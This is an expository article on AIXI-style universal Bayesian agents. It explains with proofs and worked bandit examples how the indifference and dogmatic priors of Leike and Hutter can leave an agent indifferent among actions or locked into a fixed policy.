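# Dogmatic, indifference and Gödel priors: how the choice of prior changes what a universal Bayesian agent does

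## Universal Bayesian agents and their priors

A universal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of decision-making under almost complete ignorance about what kind of world the agent is in. The agent starts with a list of every world that a computer program could describe and gives each a weight. It revises the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects under those weights. The best-known model of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so it serves as an idealised standard for what a general learning agent could achieve.

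The starting weights are the agent's prior, and the theory leaves much freedom in choosing them. The choice adds only a bounded number of errors for a system that just predicts, but it can determine everything an agent does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed this by constructing priors under which AIXI misbehaves. The indifference prior makes every action equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, and the dogmatic prior makes the agent expect to lose all future reward if it ever deviates from a fixed policy. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), added the Gödel prior, under which an agent that relies on proofs can't verify anything. The name refers to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, not to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine". All three priors give every environment in the agent's list a nonzero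 probability.

### The cycle of action and percept

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action from a finite set and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example of a robot, actions move motors and send data over a network, observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

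A policy and an environment together generate the history. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The environment ν gives the probability of each next percept, given all the actions and percepts so far. The true environment, which the agent actually faces, is written μ.

A percept can depend on any of the agent's past actions, but not on its future ones. Most work in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and often also that the agent can get from any situation to any other. The theory of universal agents drops both assumptions, so its environments can contain traps, which are low-reward parts that the agent can never leave. The extreme case, called hell in the literature, is an environment that gives reward 0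 forever, whatever the agent does.

Because rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, the model discounts them. A discount function gives each step k a weight γₖ of zero or more, and the sum of all the weights is finite. Write Γₜ for the total weight from step t onwards. If no weight remains after some step m, the agent has a lifetime of m steps and later rewards do not count. (Leike's thesis indexes this differently, so that its m is larger by one.)

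Even without such a cut-off, rewards in the far future may hardly matter. The effective horizon is the number of future steps needed to cover all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight. For ε = 0.01, weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on give a constant horizon of 44 steps. Weights of 1/t² give a horizon that grows over time and is about 99t steps at step t.

The value of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is the expected discounted reward from that point on, divided by the remaining weight:

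V = (1/Γₜ) × expectation of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …)

The division keeps values between 0 and 1. A policy that gets the top reward at every remaining step has value 1, and every policy has value 0 in hell. In any environment, two policies that act the same way up to the effective horizon differ in value by at most ε, because rewards after the horizon contribute at most ε to the value.

Suppose a Bayesian agent can pull lever A or lever B and considers only two environments possible, one rich and one poor. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while lever B gives 1 in the rich environment and 0 in the poor one. The prior assigns weight 0.4 to the rich environment and 0.6 to the poor one, and all steps within the agent's lifetime count equally. With a lifetime of one step, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for B, so the agent pulls A.

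With a lifetime of two steps, the answer changes because the first pull of B reveals the true environment. With probability 0.4 the agent gets 1, stays with B and gets another 1. With probability 0.6 it gets 0, switches to A and gets 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, an average of 0.55 per step. Pulling A twice averages 0.5, so the agent starts with B. It needs no built-in preference for exploration, because it explores whenever its prior and horizon give exploring a higher expected value.

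Suppose the poor environment also contains a trap, so that the first pull of B there ends all reward, including from lever A. The agent can then no longer fall back on A's reward if B pays nothing. Pulling B is worth an expected 0.4 a step, whenever the agent does it and however long its lifetime, so the agent always pulls A, which pays 0.5. If the true environment is the rich one, the agent earns 0.5 a step when it could have earned 1. It never finds out, because A pays 0.5 in both environments and so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

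### Weights over every environment

AIXI's list contains every lower semicomputable environment. An environment is lower semicomputable if some program can produce estimates of its probabilities that never decrease and converge to the true values, even if the program can't tell how close its estimates are. This class includes every environment with computable probabilities. Leike considers it a weak assumption that the true environment is in such a large class, since current theories of physics are computable and he knows of no evidence that the universe is not.

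A universal prior is a function w that gives every environment ν in this class a weight w(ν) above zero, with a sum of at most one. Averaging all the environments with these weights yields the universal mixture, written ξ:

ξ(percepts, given actions) = sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν(percepts, given actions)

The agent uses the mixture to predict the percepts that will follow its actions. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, and divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Weight therefore shifts toward the environments that predicted better. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their current weights.

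The weights may add up to less than one, and an environment may itself leave some probability unassigned to any next percept. The standard value function gives this missing probability a value of 0, as if it led to a state of death with no further reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved this equivalence for environments with such gaps. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating the gap as total ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst continuation. This gives the standard value whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, as when rewards range from 0 to 1 with 0 included. The theory must allow gaps because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can separate the programs that predict forever from those that eventually stop.

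The weights usually come from a universal Turing machine (UTM), a machine that can run every program. The UTM reads the agent's actions from one tape and fair coin flips from another, and treats the flips as a program. The chance that the flips begin with a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ). The mixture's probability for a sequence of percepts is the chance that the machine prints that sequence, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the programs that print it. A 10-bit program adds about one-thousandth to this sum, and a 30-bit program adds about one-billionth.

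A closely related recipe sets w(ν) to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that picks it out of an enumeration of the whole class. The two recipes are equivalent for the purposes of the theory, though the weights they give may differ. For pure sequences, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates the result that every machine fed with random bits defines a lower semicomputable distribution and, conversely, that every such distribution arises from some machine, up to a bounded factor.

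Both recipes are attractive because they favour simple environments, but "simple" here means "having a short program on this machine", so it depends on the choice of UTM. For any UTM and any strange environment, we can build a new machine that produces the strange environment as soon as it reads a 0 as the first bit, and passes the remaining bits to the old machine if the first bit is 1. The new machine can still run every program, so it is also a UTM. On it, the strange environment has a one-bit program and a weight of at least one half, while every program for the old machine becomes one bit longer.

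### AIXI and the mixing lemma

AIXI is a policy that maximises value in a universal mixture after every history. Such a policy exists under the assumptions above (bounded rewards, finitely many actions and percepts, and a finite sum of discount weights), but it is not unique. Two actions may tie for the highest value, in which case the definition allows either. More importantly, each universal prior defines its own version of AIXI.

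According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward over all environments, weighted by the prior, though it does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. (The same average, used to score any policy, is the measure known as Legg–Hutter intelligence.) This claim is correct and follows almost directly from the definition, but how much it guarantees in practice depends on the weights. *From AGI to ASI* also describes the preference for low complexity as well motivated and not arbitrary. That is a fair defence of weights of the form 2^(−length), but it does not settle which universal machine to use when measuring length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) warns that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example.

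How bad can a universal prior be while still counting as universal? The answer rests on a short result that Leike and Hutter call the mixing lemma. Let ξ be the universal mixture for some lower semicomputable universal prior w, and let ρ be any environment in the class. Choose two rational numbers q and q′, with q above zero, q′ at least zero and a sum of at most one. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture. The proof takes one line. The prior behind ξ′ gives each environment ν the weight q × w(ν), and gives ρ an additional q′. Every weight is still above zero, because q is, and the total is still at most one.

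With q = 0.01 and q′ = 0.99, the designer gives 99 percent of the prior to one chosen environment, and ξ′ still meets the formal definition of universality, as ξ does. The weight of every other environment falls by a factor of 100, which is equivalent to adding log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits to its program length.

Under the lemma, a designer has even more freedom than this suggests, because the class contains the universal mixture itself. The designer can choose a lower semicomputable ξ as the environment, or an environment that copies ξ on some histories and departs from it on others. For example, an environment ρ can match the agent's ordinary forecast exactly as long as the agent does certain things, and behave quite differently once it does anything else. ρ must still belong to the class. If the rule for departing from ξ refers to a policy, for instance, it is enough for that policy to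 be computable.

Averaging over UTMs keeps any single machine from determining the prior, but someone still has to choose the weights over machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies this construction for prediction, using a second prior to weight the machines, and describes the mixing lemma as a close relative of its first theorem. The resulting priors are equivalent as a class to those obtained from single machines.

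### Why prediction forgives a bad prior

AIXI descends from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and which predicts without taking actions. It weights all lower semicomputable ways of generating a sequence of symbols and uses their mixture to predict the next symbol. It depends on a UTM in the same way that AIXI does, but this does limited harm.

Suppose that the predictor watches an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s whose generating rule has weight 2^(−K) in the mixture, where K is the length of the shortest program for that rule. The mixture's probability for the symbols seen so far never falls below 2^(−K), because the true rule alone contributes that much. Whenever the predictor guesses the wrong symbol, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so each error cuts the mixture's probability for the sequence by at least half. Since that probability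 starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−K), the predictor makes at most K errors over the whole infinite sequence.

Any universal Turing machine (UTM) can imitate any other with a fixed piece of code, a compiler. If we change the UTM and the compiler from the old machine to the new one takes c bits, every program grows by at most c bits, whatever the sequence. This is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, and it changes the bound of K errors to K + c. By the mixing lemma, the same arithmetic applies to a prior that someone has tampered with. Giving 99 percent of the weight to a false hypothesis raises the bound by about 6.6 errors.

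Leike cautions that the constant separating the error bounds of two UTMs can be large, so no finite-time guarantee holds for all UTMs at once. A compiler of a million bits permits a million additional errors, and the bound doesn't specify when they will occur. Still, the number of errors is finite for any given sequence and UTM, even if the UTM is poorly chosen.

The halving argument works because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, so every prediction is tested.

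### What an agent never checks

An agent that acts receives percepts only for the actions it takes, so only part of the guarantee holds. When any fixed policy π runs in the true environment μ, the mixture gives the resulting history at least w(μ) times its true probability, and so learns to forecast it. Leike derives from this that the agent's estimate of the value of π converges to the true value with probability one, for every policy and every true environment in the class. Hutter had proved a weaker form, convergence in mean, in 2005. This is called on-policy convergence because it covers only the actions the agent actually takes.

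On-policy convergence holds under every universal prior, but it does not make the agent's policy a good one. That would require asymptotic optimality, a stronger property under which the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value that any policy could achieve, in every environment of the class. An agent may estimate the value of its own policy perfectly and still underestimate a better policy. It then has no reason to try the better policy, so it receives no evidence about it. In the trap example, the agent correctly estimates the value of lever A at 0.5, but it estimates the value of lever B at 0.4 when the true value is 1. Because it never pulls lever B, it never receives a percept that could correct this error.

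Martin and colleagues found the same split in AIXI's estimate of its own probability of death, which they identify with the missing probability described earlier. Along the history that the agent lives through, the estimate goes to zero whatever the true risk, so the agent comes to expect that it will survive on its present course. The estimate can stay high indefinitely for actions the agent does not take.

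This explains why a change of prior that hardly affects a predictor can determine an agent's whole future. Suppose the weight of the rich environment in the trap example rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Lever B is now worth 0.6 and lever A still 0.5, so the agent pulls B. In the rich environment, it then earns 1 at every step, whereas the agent with the original prior earns 0.5 forever. In the poor environment, it falls into the trap. The weight has changed by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 of a bit, which amounts to less than one error for a predictor. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

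Such failures can occur even though a universal prior gives every environment in its class a positive weight. A prior that gave the true environment zero weight would fail for a simpler reason. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so that weight would stay at zero whatever the agent saw. If the lever-puller were forced to pull B once in the rich environment, it would receive a reward of 1, which is impossible in the poor environment. The weight of the rich environment would then jump to 1, whether it had started at 0.4 or one in a billion. The agent doesn't pull B by choice because, by its own estimates, the pull isn't worth making.

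## The indifference prior, under which every action is equally good

The lever-puller's prior gave it a firm, mistaken preference for lever A, but a universal prior can also leave an agent with no preferences. Leike and Hutter proved that for any finite lifetime m, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which every policy is optimal after every possible history. The agent expects the same reward from repeating one action for its whole life as from experimenting carefully.

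When the lifetime is finite, the theorem gives a single UTM on which every policy is optimal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes the 2015 results as showing that any policy can be optimal on some UTM, which would allow a different machine for each policy.

### A machine that scrambles the agent's actions

Suppose that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary UTM. The proof builds a new machine, U′, that treats the first m bits of its program as a key s and the rest as a program p for U. At each of the first m steps, U′ combines the agent's action with the next bit of the key by exclusive or (xor). If the key bit is 0, U′ passes the action on to U unchanged, and if the bit is 1, it swaps the action for the other one. After step m, it passes every action on unchanged. In symbols:

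U′(s p, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, (a₁ xor s₁)…(aₜ xor sₜ)), with sₖ = 0 for every k above m

U′ is still universal because, with a key of m zeros, it never swaps anything and does whatever U would do with p. Every environment that had a program on U therefore has one on U′ that is m bits longer, so its weight stays above zero and falls by a factor of at most 2^m.

When fair coin flips supply the program for U′, the first m flips are the key. Take any string a of m actions by the agent and any string b of m actions that might reach U. Exactly one key turns a into b, namely a xor b, and that key has probability 2^(−m). So every string b reaches U with the same probability, whatever the agent does. This gives

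ξ′(first m percepts, given a) = (1/2^m) × sum over all m-bit strings b of ξ(first m percepts, given b)

The agent's actions a do not appear on the right-hand side. The key works like a one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message by combining it with random bits used only once.

The first m percepts contain every reward that counts, and no action changes their probabilities, so all policies have the same value. Partway through the agent's life, its expected reward may depend on the percepts it has received, but it is still the same for every action.

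For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter replace xor with the operation of a cyclic group, which is addition that wraps around like a clock. With three actions numbered 0, 1 and 2, the machine adds a key digit to the action and subtracts 3 if the result is 3 or more. A key digit of 2 turns action 0 into 2, action 1 into 0 and action 2 into 1. The three possible digits turn any given action into three different actions, so a random digit completely hides which action the agent took. The machine can get such digits from coin flips by reading two bits, taking 00, 01 and 10 to mean 0, 1 and 2, and reading two more whenever it gets 11.

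### A two-step example

Let the lifetime be two steps, and let p describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. The four possible keys turn p into four environments, each with a quarter of the weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent considers only these four.

| Key | Action that pays at step 1 | Action that pays at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
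| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, each action earns a reward of 1 under two of the four keys, so each has an expected reward of 0.5. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. Bayes' rule eliminates keys 10 and 11 and raises the weights of 00 and 01 to one half each. At step 2, action 1 earns the reward under key 00 and action 0 earns it under key 01, so both actions still have an expected reward of 0.5. The agent has learned the first bit of the key, but which action earns the reward at step 2 depends on the second bit.

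A policy for this problem specifies a first action, then a second action for each of the two rewards the agent might see. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies, and all of them average 0.5 reward per step. In the earlier example without a trap, the first pull of lever B was worthwhile because it showed the agent which lever to pull next. Here the first action also gives the agent information, but that information doesn't help it choose the next action, so exploration has no value.

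More evidence doesn't help the agent if the key is as long as its lifetime. With a lifetime of 20 steps, there are 2^20 keys. Suppose the agent takes action 1 ten times and receives a reward of 1 each time. This leaves 1,024 keys, and action 1 is rewarded at step 11 under exactly half of them. On an ordinary machine, "action 1 is always rewarded" would have a much shorter program than most rules under which the rewarded action keeps changing, so the agent would strongly expect action 1 to be rewarded again. On U′, all these rules have programs of the same length, so the usual preference for simple environments doesn't help the agent predict how its actions affect its rewards.

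### What the agent can still predict

The agent can still forecast percepts that don't depend on its actions. Suppose a lamp is on at every second step, whatever the agent does. Every key then produces the same percepts, and the weights of the programs for all 2^m keys add up to the weight that the lamp had on U, so the agent predicts the lamp as well as it would under the original prior.

Percepts that depend on the agent's actions are harder. Suppose action 1 always pays, the lifetime is long, and the agent happens to take action 1 at every step, so it sees only 1s. The full mixture, unlike the small example, also contains an environment that pays 1 whatever the agent does. Weight moves to that environment because it explains the 1s without needing any particular key. The agent comes to expect a reward of 1 at the next step from either action, although action 0 would pay nothing. As in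 the lever example, it is wrong only about the action it doesn't take.

If the agent instead chooses its actions by flipping a fair coin, even its forecasts for the actions it takes will be right only half the time on average during the first m steps. Action 1 brings a reward and action 0 does not, so the rewards follow the coin. But the agent's forecast of the next reward cannot depend on the action it has just chosen, however often it has seen this pattern.

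### Behaviour then depends on how ties are broken

When every action is optimal, the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. AIXI's definition allows any tie-breaking rule, even a random one. The choice of rule doesn't change the reward the agent expects under its mixture, and Leike calls it irrelevant, but it can greatly change the reward the agent actually receives. In an environment that always gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, an agent that picks the lowest-numbered action gets 0 at every step, one that picks the highest-numbered action gets 1, and one that flips a coin averages 0.5. All three agents are versions of AIXI for the same mixture ξ′, and they have equal Legg–Hutter intelligence when it is measured with ξ′.

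Under this prior, AIXI can be a trivial program. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that with a fixed lifetime, only finitely many policies differ over the steps that count, so a finite amount of information can encode the optimal one. In general, this argument doesn't identify the optimal policy, but under the indifference prior every policy is optimal, including a program that prints 0 forever.

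The prior does not favor bad actions, and an agent with a lucky tie-breaking rule may do very well. The indifference is also fragile, because it depends on an exact balance of weights. Let ρ be the environment in which action 1 gives reward 1 and action 0 gives reward 0. By the mixing lemma, 0.999ξ′ + 0.001ρ is another universal mixture. All policies still tie under ξ′, so the ρ term determines the choice, and the agent begins with action 1. It repeats action 1 if the reward is 1, but a reward of 0 rules out ρ and makes the agent indifferent again.

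The exact balance in ξ′ comes from summing over all programs under all keys. The other standard choice of weights, 2^(−K(ν)), counts only the shortest program for each environment. On the same machine U′, those weights need not balance, so actions may no longer be equally good. The theorem guarantees that some universal mixture makes every policy optimal, but not that every way of deriving weights from U′ does.

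### How the result depends on the lifetime

U′ must read the whole key before it can do anything else, so it has no programs of length m or less, which is why Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. For a lifetime of 100 steps, even the simplest environment needs a program of more than 100 bits. Compared with U, U′ can reduce the weight of an environment that reacts to every action by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, but it does not reduce the lamp's weight.

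The designer must also know the lifetime in advance and build a new machine for each value of m. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer holds. For example, if the agent has three steps but the machine has a two-bit key, the machine passes the third action on unchanged, so action 1 earns a reward of 1 at that step under all four keys in the table. The expected reward at each of the first two steps is still 0.5 whatever the agent does. A policy that ends with action 1 therefore has an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, while a policy that ends with action 0 has an expected total of 1.

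The same reasoning extends to an agent with an endless lifetime, which the theorem doesn't cover. Any m-bit key makes the agent exactly indifferent among its first m actions, and its choices matter to it from step m + 1 onwards. With discount weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, a 44-bit key covers the effective horizon for ε = 0.01, so the values of any two policies at the start of the agent's life differ by at most 0.01. The agent begins to choose at step 45, but if the true environment contains a trap, the 44 arbitrary actions may already have led into it.

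Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff induction has an analogous problem. If K, the length of the sequence's shortest program, is larger than the number of symbols the predictor will ever see, the bound of K errors guarantees nothing. For example, if a sequence is 100 symbols long and its shortest program on the chosen machine has 150 bits, the bound of 150 errors allows the predictor to get every symbol wrong. The indifferent agent is in the same position, because moving from U to U′ adds m bits to the bound and the agent's rewards count for only m steps.

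This makes the indifference prior weaker evidence of a special difficulty with action than it may first appear. For both the predictor and the agent, the harm to learning is limited if the machine stays fixed as time goes on, because the predictor eventually stops making errors and the agent eventually reaches the end of the key.

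## The dogmatic prior, under which leaving a fixed policy is expected to end all reward

The dogmatic prior can control an agent for its whole life, whereas an agent with the indifference prior begins to make real choices once it reaches the end of the key. The dogmatic prior makes the agent expect that a single departure from some fixed policy π will almost certainly end all its future reward. The agent therefore follows π and never finds out whether that expectation is correct. Leike and Hutter chose the name because the fear of hell, meaning the permanent loss of reward, makes the agent conform to π as if to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology".

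The policy can be as unhelpful as the designer likes. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a "lazy" policy, under which the agent does nothing forever. Under the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also does nothing, as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than some small amount of reward.

### The theorem

Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture, and ε any number above zero. Leike and Hutter proved that there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes next is the only optimal one after any history in which the agent has followed π so far and the value of π under ξ, given that history, is above ε.

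Because only one action is optimal here, every version of AIXI for ξ′ takes it. In the indifference theorem, by contrast, actions tie, so a lucky tie-breaking rule could still produce good behaviour.

The condition uses the value that the reference mixture ξ assigns to π, which may differ from what π would actually earn. By on-policy convergence, this difference disappears in the long run. The agent therefore follows π forever if π actually earns more than ε and the estimate never drops to ε. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the estimate stays above it, the agent keeps following a policy that earns 0.02 a step, even if another policy would earn 1.

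### How the proof works

The proof constructs a punishing environment, ν, and gives it most of the weight. As long as every action agrees with π, ν assigns each percept the same probability as ξ does. Once an action departs from π, ν returns observation 0 and reward 0 at that step and every later one.

This environment belongs to the class because a program for ν can compute what π would do, compare it with what the agent did, and either run the program that estimates ξ or print zeros. π must be computable so that the program can detect a departure from it.

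While the agent follows π, ν copies the predictions of ξ, so it learns to forecast what the agent meets as quickly as ξ does. A fixed prediction would not work. If ν predicted that following π earns exactly 0.2 at every step and the true reward were 0.3, the agent's first percept would refute ν, and the agent would no longer have reason to expect that leaving π ends all reward. A contributor to *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the theorem on the forum LessWrong, made this objection to a simplified example in which hell gave a specific small reward for following the policy.

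The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This is a universal mixture by the mixing lemma. The lemma requires rational weights, so if ε is irrational, we can use a slightly smaller rational number instead. If ε is 1 or more, the theorem holds trivially because no value exceeds 1. The two weights sum to less than one, which the definition allows, and only their ratio affects the agent's choices.

Now let h be a history in which the agent has always followed π. Both parts of the mixture gave the percepts in h the same probability, ν(h) = ξ(h). Bayes' rule therefore gives ν the weight

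½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Neither number depends on h. With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of about 0.990 before the first step and still has it after a million steps.

Two comparisons complete the proof. If the agent takes π's next action and keeps following π, both parts of the mixture expect the same reward, so the value under ξ′ equals the value under ξ, which is above ε by assumption. If the agent takes any other action, ν contributes 0. ξ contributes at most its weight times the highest possible value, which is 1. So

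value of deviating ≤ (1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε

Following π is worth more than ε and deviating is worth less than ε, so π's action is the only optimal one. The bound on the value of deviating holds even if the expected reward under ξ is the maximum at every step after the deviation, and it includes the benefit of anything the agent might learn by deviating.

A smaller ε strengthens the threat of losing all reward, while adding only modestly to program length. The mixture ξ′ multiplies the weight that each environment had in ξ by at least ε/2, which is the same as adding at most log₂(2/ε) bits to that environment's program.

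| ε | Weight of ν while the agent follows π | Most that a deviation can be worth | Bits added to every program, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.0909 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.00100 | 11.0 |

The dilution in the middle row would add fewer than eight errors for a pure predictor. The dogmatic prior needs only a few bits, whatever the agent's lifetime, whereas the indifference prior needed as many bits as the agent had steps to live. The dogmatic prior is therefore much stronger evidence that acting differs from predicting.

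### A two-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem. In Leike's definition, the agent observes only the reward, and the next reward depends only on the latest action. Each action is like pulling the arm of one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which gives the problem its name.

Let arm A pay 0.3 at every pull and arm B pay 0.9. The policy π always pulls A, and the designer sets ε = 0.01. Suppose that the agent has pulled A often enough for ξ to value π at about 0.3, and that ξ guesses correctly that a switch to B would earn 0.9. The agent's own mixture is ξ′, so it computes

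value of staying with A = 0.3

value of trying B = 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0089

Staying looks more than thirty times as good as switching. Even if ξ predicted a reward of 1 at every step after the switch, the value of trying B would be only about 0.0099. The agent pulls A again, and at the next step the calculation and weights are the same. It earns 0.6 less per step than it could have.

A designer can keep the agent on arm A forever by choosing ε small enough. Because A always pays exactly 0.3, the agent can see only one history while it follows π. Along that history, the value of π under ξ is positive after every pull, since some environment in the class fits the past and pays well from then on. This value also tends to 0.3. A sequence of positive numbers with a positive limit has a positive lower bound, so any ε below that bound is small enough.

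Like the lever-puller, the agent makes no lasting error about arm A. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demo of universal agents, concludes from on-policy convergence that a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent can decide this before its first action.

### A belief that one pull would refute

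A single pull of arm B would refute the belief that keeps the agent on arm A. After a deviation, ν gives probability 1 to "observation 0, reward 0" and probability 0 to everything else. If someone forces the agent to pull B once, it receives a reward of 0.9, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν by zero and all the weight moves to ξ. From then on the agent is an ordinary AIXI for the reference mixture, and it has seen B give three times as much reward as A.

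A single forced pull of B would change the agent's behaviour even if the result seemed to confirm the threat. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so that its average reward is still 0.9, and the forced pull gives 0. If this outcome had probability 1 under ν and 0.1 under ξ, the odds in favour of ν rise from 100:1 to 1,000:1. But under ν every action now gives 0 forever, so only ξ makes a difference to which action is best. The agent therefore chooses as an ordinary AIXI for ξ would, even though it is almost certain that it is in hell.

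The agent doesn't make the pull itself because it expects the test to lose much more reward than it gains. It assigns probability 0.99 to losing 0.3 a step forever and probability 0.01 to gaining 0.6 a step, so the expected loss is about 0.297 a step and the expected gain about 0.006.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion thought the dogmatic agent was not being stupid, since playing safe is the right thing to do given its beliefs. This view has some merit. If B were a trap, the dogmatic agent would earn 0.3 a step for life, while an agent that tried B would earn nothing. As with the earlier levers, the agent cannot learn which world it is in from any amount of experience with arm A, so its choice has to depend on the prior.

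Another contributor replied that the fault lies in the prior, which someone has constructed to make hell unnaturally probable. A third said that the same reasoning would keep a person from experimenting with suicide, which is good, but also from abandoning a religion or breaking any other frightening taboo. Whether the agent is prudent or dogmatic therefore depends on whether the threat deserved the probability the prior gave it, and a universal prior can give it any probability below 1. Added exploration, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests as a remedy, would give the agent a reason to leave its policy whether leaving is harmless or deadly.

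### When the agent gives up the policy

The prospect of losing all future reward doesn't keep the agent on π once it expects hardly any. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent can leave π only when the value of π is no higher than that.

To estimate how long this takes, suppose each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and that after n pulls of arm A with total reward s, the mixture's expected reward for the next pull is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, the Bayesian estimate when every probability of reward is equally likely at the start. A real universal mixture includes many more possibilities, so the figures below are only illustrative.

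Suppose arm A never gives a reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent that starts with an estimate of 1/2 for each arm leaves A after one unrewarded pull, because its estimate for A drops to 1/3 while its estimate for B stays at 1/2. For the dogmatic agent with ε = 0.01, the estimate for A after 97 unrewarded pulls is 1/99, still above 0.01, so by the theorem it pulls A a 98th time.

The agent may well keep pulling A for longer. The bound of 0.0099 assumes that the switch leads to a perfect future under ξ. If the switch has a value of 0.6 under ξ, it is worth only 0.0059 to the dogmatic agent, which then pulls A at least 167 times before it tries anything else. Even then it might prefer to wait, because it can still leave after following π for one more step, but under ν it can never return to the rewards of π once it has left. A value of ε or less is therefore necessary for the agent to leave π,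 but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The agent stays with an arm even longer if the arm has a good record. Suppose A paid on 30 of the first 100 pulls and then broke permanently. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 31/102, about 0.30, after those 100 pulls, and the estimate falls to 0.01 only after another 2,998 unrewarded pulls. It would fall faster under a universal mixture, because the mixture also contains environments in which arms break.

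Occasional rewards can prevent the escape. If A gives a reward once in every 50 pulls, the estimate settles near 0.02, twice the threshold, and the agent never leaves. In the LessWrong discussion, a contributor described an AIXI whose dogmatic policy is to print "I am stupid" repeatedly. An operator who consistently answered with reward 0 would eventually drive it to try something else. But the contributor suggested that with a small enough ε, the operator might be unable to punish it consistently, because cosmic rays or other accidents would occasionally produce a reward. A few isolated accidents would only delay the escape, because the agent's choice depends on the reward it expects in future. With ε at one in a million, however, an accident every 500,000 steps would keep the agent printing. By the formula above, this prior adds only about 21 bits to any program.

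The dogmatic prior does the most lasting damage when the fixed policy earns a mediocre reward, because the agent eventually leaves a policy that earns nothing. If arm A gives no reward, the agent eventually tries B and can then earn 0.9 a step, but if A gives 0.3 a step, the agent never leaves it.

### Imitating any computable policy

The proof also applies when π is a good policy. If π always pulled arm B, the dogmatic agent would earn 0.9 from the first step onward. The theorem shows that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward doesn't fall too low.

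Leike and Hutter also derived a version without that proviso. For every computable policy π and every ε above zero, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that AIXI's value at the start of its life differs from π's by less than ε. This holds in every environment, including those that no program can compute.

The proof combines the theorem with discounting. Let k be the effective horizon for ε, which is 44 steps in the earlier example with ε = 0.01. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so only finitely many histories are possible within k steps. ξ gives π a value above zero after each of them, so these values have a minimum above zero. We then choose ε′ below this minimum and use it in place of ε to build the dogmatic prior.

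Under that prior, the value of π can't fall to ε′ during the first 44 steps, whatever happens. The agent must therefore copy π exactly for those steps, and anything it does afterwards changes its value by less than 0.01 in any environment. Under Laplace's rule, the worst possible history is 44 pulls without reward, which leaves an estimate of 1/46, or about 0.022, so ε′ = 0.02 would be small enough.

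The guarantee stops at step k because an infinite life contains infinitely many histories, and their values may come arbitrarily close to zero. Under Laplace's rule, for example, 1/(n + 2) falls below any fixed ε′ if the arm gives no reward for long enough. If π does earn a reasonable reward, the agent can still keep imitating it long after step k under the original theorem.

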